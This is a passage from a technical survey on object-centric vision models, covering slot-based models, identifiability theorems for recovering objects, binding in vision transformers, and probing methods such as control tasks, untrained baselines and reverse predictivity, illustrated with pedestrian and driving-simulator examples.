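mₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

With three slots and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first slot gets a weight of 0.94 and the other two share the rest. A slot can gain weight only if others lose it, so training tends to assign each pixel to the slot that reconstructs it best. The penalty in step 6 makes the model less likely to describe the same pedestrian twice. In Slot Attention, a widely used method from 2020, slots instead compete for image features in the encoder, and the model refines the slots over several rounds.

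Kabra and colleagues tested what the slots encode by training small networks to predict an object's true position in CATER, a set of simulated videos with moving objects and a moving camera. The networks reached an R² of 0.87 to 0.89 when given the object's own slot and the time, but scored slightly below 0 when given all the other slots. So the position was tied to one slot, which a probe on the whole representation could not have shown. The evidence that the same slot holds other properties is less exact. When the researchers changed single entries of a slot, the colour, size or position of the corresponding object changed in the reconstructed image.

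Keeping each object in the same slot over time is harder than dividing a single image into objects. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In videos of a cluttered simulated playroom, Slot Attention scored 0.65 on individual frames but only 0.06 when an object had to stay in one slot throughout the video. Kabra and colleagues' model, which processes all frames together, scored 0.80. If a slot held the walking pedestrian in one frame and the standing one in the next, it would be of little use to a driving system for predicting who will cross.

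### Matching slots to an unordered list

The slots have no fixed order, so an evaluation has to pair them with the simulator's pedestrians before it can measure an error. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total error without trying every possibility.

The pairing has to apply to whole entries. Suppose a model outputs (left, standing) and (right, walking) when the truth is (left, walking) and (right, standing). If we match positions and states of motion separately, the model gets a perfect score. If we match whole entries, either pairing leaves two errors.

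A good slot should also contain no information about other objects. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) therefore takes the R² for predicting an object from its matched slot and subtracts the highest R² for predicting any other object from that slot. A slot that predicts its own pedestrian with an R² of 0.95 and another with 0.30 scores 0.65. This measure can be too strict when objects depend on each other. If pedestrians usually walk in pairs, even a perfect slot for one reveals roughly where the other is.

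### When slots must correspond to objects

Most identifiability theorems for unlabelled parameters restrict how the parameters vary, but the theorems about objects restrict how the simulator renders the objects. They therefore allow one pedestrian's parameters to depend on another's. They all guarantee recovery in blocks, which means that each slot determines one object's parameters but may mix those parameters together.

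The simulator's settings are s = (s₁, …, s_K), where sₖ lists the parameters of object k. Brady and colleagues call a simulator compositional if, in every scene, each pixel responds to small changes in at most one object's parameters. Different objects can affect the same pixel in different scenes, as they must if they move.

A second condition, irreducibility, prevents one entry from describing two objects. It uses the number of independent ways a group of pixels can change when the parameters change (formally, the rank of a matrix of derivatives). For any division of an object's pixels into two groups, this number must be smaller for the whole object than the sum of the numbers for the two groups. For example, a pedestrian's head and legs both change with the pedestrian's sideways position and distance. The number is two for each group and two for the whole pedestrian, which is less than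 the groups' sum of four.

The theorem assumes that the simulator is smooth and one-to-one, and that the model's representation has exactly as many numbers as the simulator has parameters. If the representation is a smooth, invertible function of the image, and the decoder that inverts it is compositional, each slot in the representation corresponds to exactly one object.

For example, suppose a scene contains two pedestrians, A and B, with two parameters each, and the model has four numbers to describe them. One slot draws all of B plus A's head, while the other draws A's legs. The first slot needs two numbers for B and two for A's head, and the second needs two more for A's legs. That makes six numbers, more than the model's four, so this faulty division does not fit. The slots could use fewer numbers by drawing parts of A jointly, but then some pixels would depend on both slots, which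 compositionality rules out. Without irreducibility, A's head and legs might need only one number each, and the faulty division would fit.

Brady and colleagues tested whether models separate objects on 180 models trained on synthetic data with two, three or five objects. Models recovered the true objects when they reconstructed the data well and had little overlap between slots, the parts of the representation meant to hold one object each. Three existing kinds of model, trained on images of two to four simple shapes, followed the same trend less cleanly. These models used 64 numbers to represent at most 20 parameters, and their slots also contained information about other objects.

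**Contributions that add up.** The condition in Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, is weaker. Several objects may affect the same pixel, provided that their contributions add:

g(s) = g₁(s₁) + … + g_K(s_K).

If a model with a decoder of this form reconstructs every training image exactly, its slots correspond to the true objects. The proof also requires that the images depend on the parameters in a sufficiently nonlinear way, that each object's own contribution determines its parameters, and that a path within the training range connects any two training settings.

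The need for nonlinearity is easy to see with one parameter per object. Let a faulty model store u = s₁ + s₂ and v = s₁ − s₂. A pixel with the value s₁ + 3s₂ equals 2u − v, which is still a sum of separate contributions, so the model can reconstruct it. But a pixel with the value s₁² equals

u²/4 + uv/2 + v²/4,

and no additive decoder can produce the term uv. (In a pixel with the value s₁² + s₂² the mixed terms cancel, so the proof requires the pixels to respond in enough different ways.)

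Accurate reconstruction alone does not ensure that a representation separates objects. Lachapelle and colleagues tested additive and ordinary decoders on 64 by 64 pixel images of two balls, and both kinds reconstructed the images accurately. When the balls could move in two dimensions, the score for matching slots to balls was 92 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 54 with an ordinary one. When one ball's position depended on the other's, the scores were 99.9 and 78.

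An additive decoder can also draw new combinations of objects, such as two balls in the upper half of the image when the training images had at most one there. For perception, the encoder must correctly infer the objects in such images. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that it will if the decoder meets certain structural conditions and training also keeps the encoder and decoder consistent with each other.

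**Objects that interact.** Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to affect each other's appearance, as long as parts of the same object interact in a more complex way than parts of different objects do. They measure complexity by derivatives. At order 0, two objects never affect the same pixel. At order 1, their contributions add. At order 2, the image can also contain products such as s₁s₂, but no mixed terms of higher degree. They prove the result up to order 2, again under technical conditions on the simulator and the range of settings, and conjecture that it holds for higher orders. The two earlier theorems are essentially the order 0 and order 1 cases.

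### What occlusion, shadows and crowds break

| Condition on the simulator | One person partly hides another | A shadow or reflection falls on another object | Two people look identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| one object per pixel | fails along the border | fails | fails |
| contributions add | fails | fails, unless a known transformation makes them add | fails |
| products of two parameters allowed | fails at sharp edges | holds for simple interactions only | fails |

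Occlusion is a problem even when both pedestrians remain partly visible. Suppose that, against a black background, pedestrian A alone would give a pixel a brightness of 0.6 and pedestrian B alone 0.2. If B stands in front of A, the pixel has a brightness of 0.2, but an additive decoder produces 0.8, because A's contribution depends only on A's parameters, which have not changed. The products allowed at order 2 don't solve this either, since a low-degree polynomial cannot abruptly reduce A's contribution to zero as B's edge passes.

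Shadows are sometimes easier, because a shadow multiplies the brightness of a surface by some factor and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies if a known, reversible function turns the image into a sum. The theorem would cover a pedestrian's shadow on a parked van if the shadow's outline did not depend on the van. If the van can move, the outline depends on both objects and the logarithm no longer separates them.

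A crowd on an ordinary street violates several of the theorems' assumptions. The simulator is not one-to-one, because exchanging two identical pedestrians leaves the image unchanged. The number of pedestrians varies, whereas the theorems fix the number of objects. Crowds also contain many occlusions.

Slot-based models can still work outside these conditions. Their decoders use competing weights, which let one object replace another at a pixel. An additive decoder cannot do this, so the additive theorem does not cover these models. In CATER, Kabra and colleagues' model assigned shadows to the objects that cast them, apparently because each shadow moved with its object.

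A less restrictive decoder can capture interactions that a strict one misses. Brady and colleagues trained a transformer with two penalties. One limits the amount of information in the slots, and the other discourages pixels from drawing on several slots. They compared it with other models on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with two to six objects that cast shadows and reflect each other. The first score below measures whether the most influential slot at each pixel belongs to the right object. The second measures how much each pixel depends on a single slot.

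| Model | Right object | Single slot per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, each slot drawn separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| transformer, no penalties | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| transformer, information penalty only | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| transformer, both penalties | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The first model had the best scores but failed to reproduce the reflections, which require pixels to depend on two objects. The transformer with both penalties reproduced them. Most of its improvement came from limiting the information in the slots, and the penalties only approximate the theorem's conditions, so the experiment is weak evidence for the theorem. The scores also concern pixels, so they don't test whether a slot combines the right position with the right state of motion.

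### Binding without slots

Most vision models have no slots. A vision transformer keeps a list of activations for each patch of the image, and cognitive scientists have doubted that such a network can group patches into objects, partly because it lacks the repeated feedback thought to support binding in the brain. Li and colleagues tested this with a probe that receives the activations x and y of two patches and predicts whether they belong to the same object. Its score has the form

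xᵀWy + b,

where training fits the matrix W and the number b.

The formula needs products because sums can fail to separate patches of the same object from patches of different objects. Suppose one activation is +1 on every patch of pedestrian A and −1 on every patch of pedestrian B. The product of the activations on two patches is +1 if the patches belong to the same pedestrian and −1 otherwise. The sum of the two activations is 2 or −2 for the same pedestrian and 0 for different pedestrians, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. In the experiments, probes with products did much better than probes that only added.

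On ADE20K, a set of labelled photographs, always answering that two patches belong to different objects would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The best probe on DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels to give similar outputs for different views of the same image, reached 90.2%. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, reached 82.9%. MAE, which is trained to fill in missing patches, reached only 76.3%. Since MAE is also a vision transformer, the architecture alone does not produce the grouping.

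Li and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that the probe uses. When they shuffled it between patches, the accuracy of a retrained network that outlines individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, measured by overlap with the true outlines. Replacing it partly or wholly with the average for the correct object raised the accuracy to as much as 37.0%. Shuffling also worsened the model's own training loss, which suggests that the grouping is useful to the model, but they do not claim to have shown that it affects performance on other tasks.

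An overall accuracy of 90% can hide failures in exactly the scenes that matter here. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe links nearby patches of an object much more reliably than distant ones. For a distance of d patches, the probability of linking two patches of the same object roughly follows

P(d) = a exp(−d/λ) + c.

On COCO, another photograph collection, DINOv3 had λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The exact values depend on the probe, but the decline appeared with all three types Singal tried. On ADE20K, accuracy for patches of the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of at least 64.

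The link between a pedestrian's head and feet could be weakest for the pedestrian nearest the car, because a nearer pedestrian spans more patches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide, an adult is about 6 patches tall at 20 metres and 26 patches tall at 5 metres. With λ = 5.5, the distance-dependent part of the signal falls to about a third over 6 patches and to about 1% over 26.

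Two pedestrians also belong to the same class, which makes them harder to separate. The probe correctly separated patches of different objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects shared a class. Comparing patches by the similarity of their activations gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance explains only part of the effect. In a test image with several red cars, Li and colleagues saw the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguish individual cars and the later layers increasingly group them together. A planner that reads only the final layer may therefore receive a representation that groups two pedestrians together, even if an earlier layer distinguished them.

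The theorems do not hold under occlusion, but occlusion made almost no difference to the probe's results when Singal compared objects of equal size. This result covers only visible patches.

Both studies test whether patches belong together, which is only part of binding. A network could group a pedestrian's patches correctly and still fail to encode whether that pedestrian is walking. A more direct test would use a simulator to render pairs of scenes that are identical except that the two pedestrians' states of motion are swapped, then train a probe to predict the state of the person at a given position. A probe on the four-unit layer would do no better than chance.

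### Are object-centred architectures still needed?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models, which outline the objects in an image, have largely achieved what slots were meant to do. Once a segmentation model has outlined the objects, an ordinary encoder can process each one separately. In their tests, this gave much better object representations than slot-based methods, and it handles any number of objects. It also removes most of the binding problem, because an encoder that receives only the walking pedestrian's pixels cannot attach the walking to someone else.

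Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They suggest that better training objectives or small changes to a transformer could strengthen the binding it already has, without adding a separate slot module, which can be difficult to scale and train.

The argument for dedicated architectures is that an object's outline does not supply its parameters, and cutting the object out of the image can remove the evidence needed to recover them. For example, an encoder that receives only a rescaled cut-out of a pedestrian no longer has the position of the feet relative to the horizon, which can distinguish a nearby child from a distant adult. A cut-out can also omit reflections and shadows, which carry information about one object in the pixels of another. Singal's results also weaken the argument that ordinary transformers already bind well enough, at least for large objects and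 for several objects of one class.

Developers have less reason to use unsupervised slots with a simulator than with photographs, because the simulator can supply every object's outline and parameters as labels. A network can then learn directly to output one entry per visible pedestrian, with the Hungarian algorithm matching outputs to labels during training. Slots are still useful when those labels are missing or when the model has to follow objects through a video. No theorem yet guarantees that either approach works on a crowded street.

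## What can be decoded from trained models, and what does decoding show?

No theorem covers realistic street scenes, so researchers test what a trained network encodes by probing it on rendered scenes. Probes for an object's position often score very high. But probes on the raw pixels or on an untrained network may also score high, so a score means little unless it is compared with those baselines.

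### Locating objects

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, compared four video models as components of a robot planner. The models had learned from real video but the robot arm was simulated, so the researchers first used linear probes to check whether the models' frozen features contained the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. They compared the probes with two baselines.

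| Basis of the prediction | Error for the hand (mm) | Error for the object (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| always guessing the mean | 210.5 | 189.0 |
| raw pixels | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| VideoPrism | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 11.4 | 9.8 |

V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, locates the object to within about a centimetre. If the reported errors are root-mean-square errors, they correspond to an R² of about 0.997 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for the pixels. For the hand, the pixels alone give about 0.97, perhaps because the arm fills more of the image, so the features add much less there. Alrasheed and colleagues present the table as a check on their set-up, not a finding. The baselines don't include an untrained network, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain over pixels came from training.

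They also trained a small network to predict future features from the current ones and the robot's actions. The object's position was still decodable from V-JEPA 2 features predicted ten steps ahead, with an error of 19.7 mm, compared with 8.6 mm for features computed from the true future frame.

### A model trained only on simulated images

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of what training on a simulator produces, because the model learns only from simulated frames. It learns to compress each frame into 192 numbers and to predict the next frame's numbers from the current ones and the action taken. The training loss includes the SIGReg term, as in LeJEPA. The network never receives positions or angles as labels.

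In Push-T, a simulator in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane, linear probes recovered the block's location with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with a correlation of 0.902. With nonlinear probes, both correlations were at least 0.99. In OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, a linear probe recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.997. But for the cube's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was 0.062 with a linear probe and 0.164 with a nonlinear one.

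All three models that Maes and colleagues compared did badly on the cube's yaw, including one that uses DINOv2 features. The researchers suggest that fine rotational detail is hard to encode in a compact representation. Another possible reason is that the image doesn't determine the angle if the cube's sides look alike, whereas a T looks different at every angle.

A nonlinear probe recovered the yaw of the robot's gripper from DINOv2 features with a correlation of 0.917, so the image must contain this information. With LeWorldModel's features, the correlation was 0.213, so its encoder had either discarded most of the information or stored it in a form that the probe could not read.

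In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and trained it on TwoRoom, a simple environment in which a dot moves between two rooms. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.9977, a correlation of 0.9988. Maes and colleagues had reported 0.996. TwoRoom has no block, so the reproduction did not test whether a block's orientation can be decoded.

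Singh's training runs also show that a position score reveals little about the rest of a model. In one run, the predictor didn't learn properly because the code supplied the actions incorrectly and there were other mismatches in the data preparation. A corrected run reached a loss 36 times lower, but linear probes for position scored almost the same on the two encoders, 0.9977 on the first and 0.9971 on the second. The variance of the activations was spread over about 19 effective dimensions in the first encoder and about 68 in the second.

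The way a researcher fits a probe can affect its score more than the difference between two models does. In quick probes that Singh fitted during training on far fewer frames, the corrected run scored about five percentage points lower. The gap shrank to 0.0006 when both encoders were tested the same way on the same 4,000 frames.

### Position and motion in a video generator

*RIGIDBENCH* (2026) compares how well several physical variables can be decoded from a single model. Jain and Wu simulated everyday objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding in photorealistic scenes, and passed noised versions of the videos through Wan 2.2, a video generator. For each object at each moment, they averaged the activations of the patches it covered. They fitted a separate probe for each variable at every combination of 30 layers and five noise levels, which gave 150 scores per variable.

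The physics engine computes most of these variables at every step from the initial set-up, rather than taking them as user settings, but the simulator still provides their exact values.

| Variable | Mean R², linear probe | Best R², linear probe | Best R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| orientation | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| velocity | −14.96 | −1.50 | 0.28 |
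| acceleration | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| angular velocity | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| direction of contact | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Position was the only continuous variable that probes recovered strongly throughout the network. Probes also detected fairly well whether an object was touching something, with an AUROC of 0.80 for linear probes, where 0.5 is chance.

Jain and Wu point out that other researchers had recovered speed and acceleration from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, so weak velocity scores are not a general property of video models. Those probes used a summary of a whole clip containing one object, which may make motion easier to recover than probing one object at one moment.

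Jain and Wu also trained Wan further on 5,000 of the simulated videos. The mean linear R² for position rose from 0.71 to 0.79, and the AUROC for contact rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Few studies compare a model before and after training on simulated data, but the probes' test videos came from the same 5,000, so the results don't show that the improvement extends to new videos.

### Predicting failures in CARLA

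Not all probes on driving models target the simulator's parameters. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) probed three camera-based models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on 220 routes in CARLA. Each model keeps separate lists of activations for nearby road users, the car's own plan and the map. The probe computes one weighted sum for each item and combines these sums, giving the highest the most weight.

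The combined score predicts whether the car will collide, run a red light, ignore a stop sign or leave its route within the next two seconds. On DriveTransformer it reached an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that checks the car's recent plans and controls for inconsistency. With a threshold that raised false alarms in at most 5% of safe frames, each method warned of about half of the failures.

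Whether a model is about to fail depends on the scene, the model's own driving and what happens next, so no single simulator parameter corresponds to failure. A probe for failure could score well by detecting busy junctions, where failures may be more common, even if the activations did not encode where any pedestrian stood. Theodoridis and colleagues' CARLA probes for pedestrians are more informative about the parameters themselves.

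### Which parameters are easy to decode

Across these studies, probes recover the position of a visible object more reliably than any other parameter. Results for orientation and motion are mixed and often poor. Several features of the images and tests probably contribute to this pattern.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated simple faces from 15 parameters and probed DINOv3 with its trained weights and with random ones. Probes recovered the parameters that affect many pixels (the face's position, size and skin colour) as accurately from the random network as from the trained one, with an R² above 0.85. For small details, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23 with random weights and between 0.67 and 0.99 with trained weights.

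Many of the objects that Jain and Wu simulated, including oranges, baseballs and tin cans, are round or nearly round, so some of the orientation information missing from Wan may never have been in the images.

A linear probe's score depends on how the researcher writes down the parameter. Suppose a layer stores a pedestrian's heading θ perfectly, as cos θ and sin θ. Linear probes for cos θ and sin θ would each reach an R² of 1, but if headings are spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, a linear probe for θ itself would reach only 0.61. This is because θ jumps between 180 and −180 degrees at the ends of its range, while any weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ changes continuously with heading.

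How well parameters can be decoded may depend on how many objects the scene contains. When Kutluozen and colleagues put two faces in each image and tried to decode the parameters of the left and right faces, no parameter had an R² above about 0.45. A linear probe applies the same weights to every image, but which activations describe the left face may depend on where both faces are.

### Random labels and untrained networks

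Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes to its own score. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels from a language model's representations. The language model cannot have encoded these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one. A linear probe and a small neural network identified parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network was much better at predicting the random labels and therefore less selective.

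A simulator allows the same test. Suppose it uses 50 figures for its pedestrians. A researcher can assign each figure a random number and train a probe to predict that number from new images of the same figures. If the probe predicts the random numbers about as accurately as it predicts the figures' heights, its accuracy on height may show only that it can recognise each figure and look up its height.

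As a simpler control, Jain and Wu shuffled the labels among the training examples, and the R² for position fell to about zero. This rules out errors such as the same video appearing in both the training and test data. It doesn't measure how much the probe can compute on its own, because shuffling leaves no rule to learn, so even a very flexible probe will fail on new examples.

Probing an untrained network tests how much of the score comes from the image and the architecture. Jain and Wu fitted the same probes to a copy of Wan's main network with random weights. The figures are mean R² values for position.

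| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| random weights | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| trained | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| trained further on simulated videos | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The nonlinear probe scores 0.88 on the trained model, but it also scores 0.77 on a model with random weights. Jain and Wu explain that the compressed video and its division into patches already contain spatial information, and that a nonlinear probe can extract much of it even from an untrained model. The contribution of training is much clearer with a linear probe.

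Comparisons with an untrained baseline can be unfair to the baseline. Researchers usually fit linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to avoid overfitting. Kutluozen and colleagues found that the activations of untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those of trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them and incurs a larger penalty. In one of their tests, tuning the penalty for each network instead of keeping it fixed raised an untrained DINOv3's score from 0.33 to 0.66, and the trained DINOv3's from 0.88 to 0.91.

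### Why wide random networks permit decoding

Untrained networks do so well for a mathematical reason, which Kutluozen and colleagues take from earlier work on random features. A random feature is a fixed nonlinear function of the image with randomly chosen settings, such as a unit in an untrained network. Suppose we can write a parameter as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with d random features contains a sample of them. The weighted average over this sample estimates the parameter, much as a poll of d people estimates the opinion of a country, and its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. For k parameters,

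expected squared error ≤ kK²R² / d,

where K is a limit on the size of any feature and R (a different quantity from R²) measures how complicated the parameters are as functions of the image. A weighted average is exactly what a linear probe computes, so a probe with enough training data can do at least as well. Making the network ten times wider reduces the bound to a tenth, even though the network has learned nothing.

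The theorem doesn't imply that every real network is wide enough. For a parameter with a very complicated relation to the pixels, such as the distance of a half-hidden pedestrian in a crowded street, R could be so large that no practical width would be enough. But for simple parameters and wide layers, we should expect accurate linear decoding with or without training.

### Predicting the representation from the parameters

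Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend adding a test in the opposite direction, called reverse predictivity. The reverse test predicts the representation h from the parameters s, using the best formula of the form Ws + c, where W is a matrix of weights and c a constant:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Ws − c‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

The result is the share of all the variance in the activations that is a linear function of the parameters.

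Suppose a layer has 100 units with equal variance. One holds a pedestrian's sideways position, another the distance, and the other 98 hold independent details of the background. A linear probe recovers both parameters perfectly, but the reverse R² is 2/100 = 0.02. If each background unit had a hundredth of that variance, the reverse R² would be 2/(2 + 0.98) = 0.67, and the probe's score would still be 1. Klindt and colleagues applied the same test to the simulated robot arm.

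Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the method in a small simulation where they knew everything about the data. They drew two parameters uniformly from a square, scrambled them with 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the result to two-layer networks. They trained some networks to report the two parameters and left others with random weights. The results below are for networks with a width of 1,024 units.

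| Network | R² for decoding the parameters | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

A linear probe cannot distinguish these networks, but the geometry of their activations is quite different. In the network trained with weight decay, the activations lie almost exactly on a plane, where they form a copy of the original square. In the random network, they form a curved surface spread over hundreds of dimensions.

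Weight decay is a training rule that penalises large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues propose that it encourages the network to give a parameter more of the variance in its activations, because the output layer needs large weights to read a parameter from a direction with little variance. For example, if a parameter with a standard deviation of 1 sits in a direction where the activations vary by only 0.01, the output layer needs a weight of 100 to read it.

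### Pretrained encoders on SVG-World

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a program that draws scenes with four people and two animals. It can draw a scene from the same parameters in two styles, an underwater world and the Wild West. The tests use 12 parameters, the sideways position and depth of each of the six figures. Each figure stays in its own lane, so a probe doesn't need to distinguish between them.

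They probed six vision transformers and a ResNet, together with an untrained copy of each. Only DeiT and the ResNet learned from class labels.

Comparing models by their reverse scores requires a further adjustment. A linear prediction from 12 parameters can vary in at most 12 directions, so it can't explain more variance than the 12 directions in which the activations vary most. For the medium-sized DINOv3 on the underwater images, these directions contain 61% of the variance, so its reverse R² of 0.21 is 35% of the highest possible value. The table gives this percentage of the maximum, averaged over both styles, with the trained network first in each cell and the untrained one second.

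| Encoder | R² for decoding | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
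| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

For the transformers, training raises the decoding score by less than a factor of two but the reverse score by a factor of about seven to eleven. Training therefore gives the positions a much larger part in the representation than the decoding scores alone suggest. Still, the 12 positions take up at most 38% of what they could. The positions can be decoded at least as well from the larger DINOv3 models as from the smaller ones, but they account for a smaller share of the larger models' variance, presumably because those models also encode more of everything else.

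The last column shows the transfer test, in which the researchers fitted a probe on one style, applied it to the other, and measured the correlation between the predicted and true positions. In a version of this test that used the average over all patches of the medium DINOv3, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's advantage was as large across styles as within one, which Kutluozen and colleagues consider their strongest sign that it encodes position independently of the drawing style.

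The correlations overstate how well the probe works in the new style, because errors of scale and offset don't affect them. Without correction, the transferred probe had an R² of −58.8. After the researchers rescaled its output using half of the new images, the R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks.

Some comparisons also weaken the case that these scores measure learning. An untrained CLIP transfers almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet transfers better than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave the ResNet out of their overall counts because its normalisation layers behave unusually before training. Raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, give a decoding R² of 0.995 and reach 42% of their ceiling, both higher than for any transformer in the table. When objects move in simple ways across a drawn scene,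 their positions account for much of the variation in the pixels, and therefore in any representation that stays close to the pixels.

This effect is stronger for images of a single object on a plain background. On 3D Shapes, the trained and untrained DINOv3 both decoded the parameters with an R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. The result also depended on how the parameters were encoded, and the trained network did slightly better when all of them, including the circular ones, were plain index numbers. On real photographs of celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as wearing glasses, trained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

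### What a low reverse score leaves open

A low reverse score means that the chosen parameters do not linearly account for most of the variation in the representation, but the network may still have recovered them. The layer that stores a pedestrian's heading as cos θ and sin θ encodes only the heading and determines it exactly. Yet the best linear prediction of this layer from θ has a reverse R² of only 0.30, because the activations lie on a circle.

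The score also falls whenever a network encodes something not on the researcher's list. If a layer encoded ten independent parameters of a street scene perfectly linearly and with equal variance, a reverse test for any one of them would give 0.1. Such a low score would be a poor reason to criticise a driving model, which has to represent the road and other vehicles as well as the pedestrian. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore doubt that general-purpose encoders should score near 1.

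A parameter can account for only a small share of the variance in a network's representations and still be important to its computation, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in experiments with easy and hard features.

An ordinary linear probe can also decode a feature inaccurately even when the network represents it linearly. A network may represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then has its own direction, but the directions overlap, so a linear probe for one feature also picks up traces of others. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that accurate linear decoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation. They recommend reporting decoding accuracy together with the reverse score and its ceiling, the directions in which the parameters' variance lies, and a transfer test.

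### Equal outputs, disordered internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) argues more generally that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly in how well they are organised internally. Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program made new ones by randomly changing the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same pictures.

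The two kinds of network drew almost identical images, for example of a skull. But in the bred network, maps of what each inner unit computed across the picture showed an orderly structure that reflected the skull's symmetry, and changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. The units in the conventionally trained network showed no such order, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in arbitrary ways.

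They call this disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the shape shared by both halves of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that large models also have such representations, and that this makes it harder for them to generalise and learn new things.

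A perception model could be fractured, with separate mechanisms doing the same job, and a probe could still decode its representations perfectly. Suppose a network has one mechanism for pedestrians on the left of the road and another for those on the right. A linear probe can read both and report the position of every pedestrian. The split would show only if something affected one mechanism and not the other, such as further training on snowy scenes in which everyone walks on the left.

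One weakness of the argument is that each conventionally trained network had to reproduce only a single picture. The mouth in that picture never moved, so training did not favour a separate control for it. The Picbreeder networks had passed through many generations of different pictures, which may explain their orderly structure just as well as the breeding method does. A simulator can vary each parameter independently across millions of images, and under the conditions of the LeJEPA theorem every optimum then has the same linear layout.

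*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models grow, their representations become more alike across different architectures and kinds of data, and approach a shared description of the world. If so, the internal structure of a large model is less arbitrary than the skull experiment suggests. But similarity between models is not evidence that their representations are well organised, since networks can also learn the same shortcut, such as the zebra crossings.

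The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues supports part of each position. It confirms that networks with equally accurate outputs can have different internal layouts. However, gradient descent does not always produce disordered layouts, since it trained both networks and adding weight decay was enough to make the layout almost perfectly linear. How much disorder exists in large perception models is an open question that decoding scores alone cannot answer.

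## Does the model use the parameters that can be decoded?

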